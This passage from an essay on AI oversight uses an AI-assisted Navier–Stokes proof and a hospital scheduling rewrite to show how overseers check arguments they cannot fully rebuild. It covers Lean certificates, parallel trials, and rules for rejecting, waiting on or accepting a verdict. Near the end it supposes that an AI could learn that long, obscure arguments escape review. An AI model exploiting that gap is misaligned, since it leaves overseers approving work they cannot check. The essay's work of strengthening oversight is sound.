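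Thanks to Lei and Ren, it is possible to see what this would involve for the Navier–Stokes proof. The root of the tree is to find a flow and a smooth outside force that together obey the equations, with a speed that grows without limit as time approaches 1. The main goals are these:

1. Build a background flow that swirls, collapses inward and reaches infinite speed at time 1. It doesn't quite obey the equations. Most of the error amounts to a missing transport of momentum in a ring-shaped region around the axis.
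2. Add small, rapid ripples in that region, so that their average effect supplies the missing transport.
3. Correct the smaller errors that the ripples introduce, and repeat, so that each round leaves less.
4. Treat whatever error remains as the outside force, and show that it stays smooth even at time 1.

The examiner would then ask why ripples can do this when they go up as much as down. The overseer needs only school algebra to answer. A ripple of the form a cos s averages to zero, but the equations contain the velocity multiplied by itself, and a² cos² s averages to a²/2. So the ripples hardly change the average flow but do carry momentum on average.

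The next question could be why the direction of the missing transport matters so much for the first goal. Because a²/2 is never negative, changing a ripple's size can't reverse its effect. The proof uses two families of ripples, each carrying momentum in its own direction. Together they can supply transport only in directions between those two, so the background flow's missing transport must also lie between them.

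That raises a problem for the third goal, since the later errors can point in any direction. The solution is to keep the original ripple and add a much smaller one in step with it. If its size is b, the new total is (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². The middle term changes sign with b, so it can correct an error in either direction. The last term is much smaller and goes into the next round of corrections.

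An overseer who can explain all this knows the reasons for some of the most important decisions in a proof whose readable version takes nearly 300 pages. They can also explain what changes if the problem allows no outside force, as in the version that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* says most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. Without a force, the fourth goal has nowhere to put the remaining error. The corrections make that error very smooth and very small near the breakdown, but it would need to be exactly zero, so this plan doesn't settle the version without a force. Someone with only the certificate would know that the theorem includes a force, but not what the force is for.

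Partial rebuilding shows that the theorem is true and that the overseer knows why the approach works. But the overseer can't adapt the lower parts of the argument or say which of them would still hold after a change.

The overseer learns the plan from the written proof, but the certificate covers the Lean version, and the two can differ. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares them and finds that one estimate, in Lemma 8.6, is weaker in the Lean version. This doesn't affect the theorem, because Lean checked a complete proof of it. But an overseer who tells the examiner "Lean covers Lemma 8.6" is relying on a stronger statement than the one Lean checked. For each node that the overseer leaves to a certificate, somebody should find the matching formal lemma and compare the two statements. AGMAI asks laboratories to publish machine-readable links between the text and the Lean code,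 which would make this much quicker.

### Verdicts that no program can check

Suppose an AI agent rewrites the hospital's whole appointment system and concludes, in a 2,000-page argument, that every clinic can switch to it on Sunday. The engineers could divide the argument among themselves, or one of them could learn the top level of the plan. Either way, they would be worse off than the mathematicians.

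Part of the argument might get a certificate, because a program could check that the new code meets a written specification, for instance that it never gives two patients the same slot. But no program can check that the specification covers what the clinics actually do. Receptionists at one clinic may deliberately book a patient into two neighbouring slots when an interpreter is coming, and a new system that forbids this would cause problems there. The theorem's formal statement has a similar weakness, but it is a single document that an expert can read in a few days at most. The hospital's assumptions are spread across the 2,000 pages, and some aren't written down anywhere.

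An engineer who knows only the top of the hospital plan has to rely on the AI whose verdict is in question for the rest. An overseer in the same position with the Navier–Stokes plan can rely on Lean, which checks proofs the same way whether or not the AI's argument is sound.

The engineers can reduce this problem by finding another check for each part nobody has rebuilt. They could run the new system alongside the old one for a week and compare the bookings, and ask a receptionist at each clinic to try their ten most common tasks. They can also look for errors in a part they have no time to rebuild. None of these checks is as good as a certificate, but their results don't depend on whether the AI's explanation is convincing.

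### What a fail should lead to

When an overseer fails the test, the organisation first has to find out whether the problem is the overseer or the argument. If a colleague with similar training passes, someone else can review this verdict, and the overseer may need more time or practice. If nobody can pass the test, or nobody can write it, the organisation has to reject the verdict, wait, or accept it on other grounds.

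**Rejecting it** is right when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo and only the AI's argument supports the verdict. But the organisation will then turn down good proposals along with bad ones. Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes and nobody can follow its arguments for them. If 95 of the changes would each save 40 hours and the other five would each need 500 hours of repairs, accepting them all would save 1,300 hours. If those five each needed 1,000 hours of repairs, it would lose 1,200 hours.

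That calculation requires the share of bad changes, which is hard to find out when people can't follow the arguments. People can estimate it from the AI's record, but only roughly. If they have checked 300 of its earlier verdicts and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be around 1%, since at that rate a run of 300 correct verdicts happens about one time in twenty. Those 300 were also verdicts that people were able to check, so they are much weaker evidence about the ones that people can't.

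**Waiting** makes sense when more time is likely to help, usually because the argument's only problem is its length. For a theorem, a delay of two months rarely does any harm, and funding of the kind AGMAI wants from the laboratories could shorten it. The overseer should also send the argument back and ask for a version in familiar terms, with reasons for the main splits, because that takes an AI minutes. If the obstacle is a missing idea or a missing plan, the wait could last for years. It is better to set a date for choosing one of the other two options than to leave the verdict pending indefinitely.

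Accepting the AI's conclusion on other grounds is fine when those grounds would be good enough by themselves, as a formal certificate is for a theorem. For the new appointment system, the grounds might be a trial in two clinics, with the old system ready to take over within an hour. The approval should record that nobody rebuilt the argument, what the decision relied on instead, and what would reopen the decision. Otherwise, people will later assume that the engineer who signed the approval understood the argument.

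Any fixed policy has a serious drawback. If an organisation always requires a pass, it can make only decisions whose reasons its people can follow. As AI systems improve, that could mean giving up many useful results, including theorems whose truth nobody disputes. But if the organisation waives the test whenever an argument is too hard, the test will apply only to easy arguments, where overseers least need it, and they will approve the hardest ones on trust in the AI. An AI system that learns from people's approval of its verdicts could also learn that long, obscure arguments avoid the test.

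So people should never waive the test because an argument is difficult. The hospital could accept a verdict when nobody has passed the test only if someone can name another check that would probably have caught a mistake, and can say how to reverse the decision if that check was wrong. By that rule, the engineers may try the new system in two clinics on Sunday but not in all of them.
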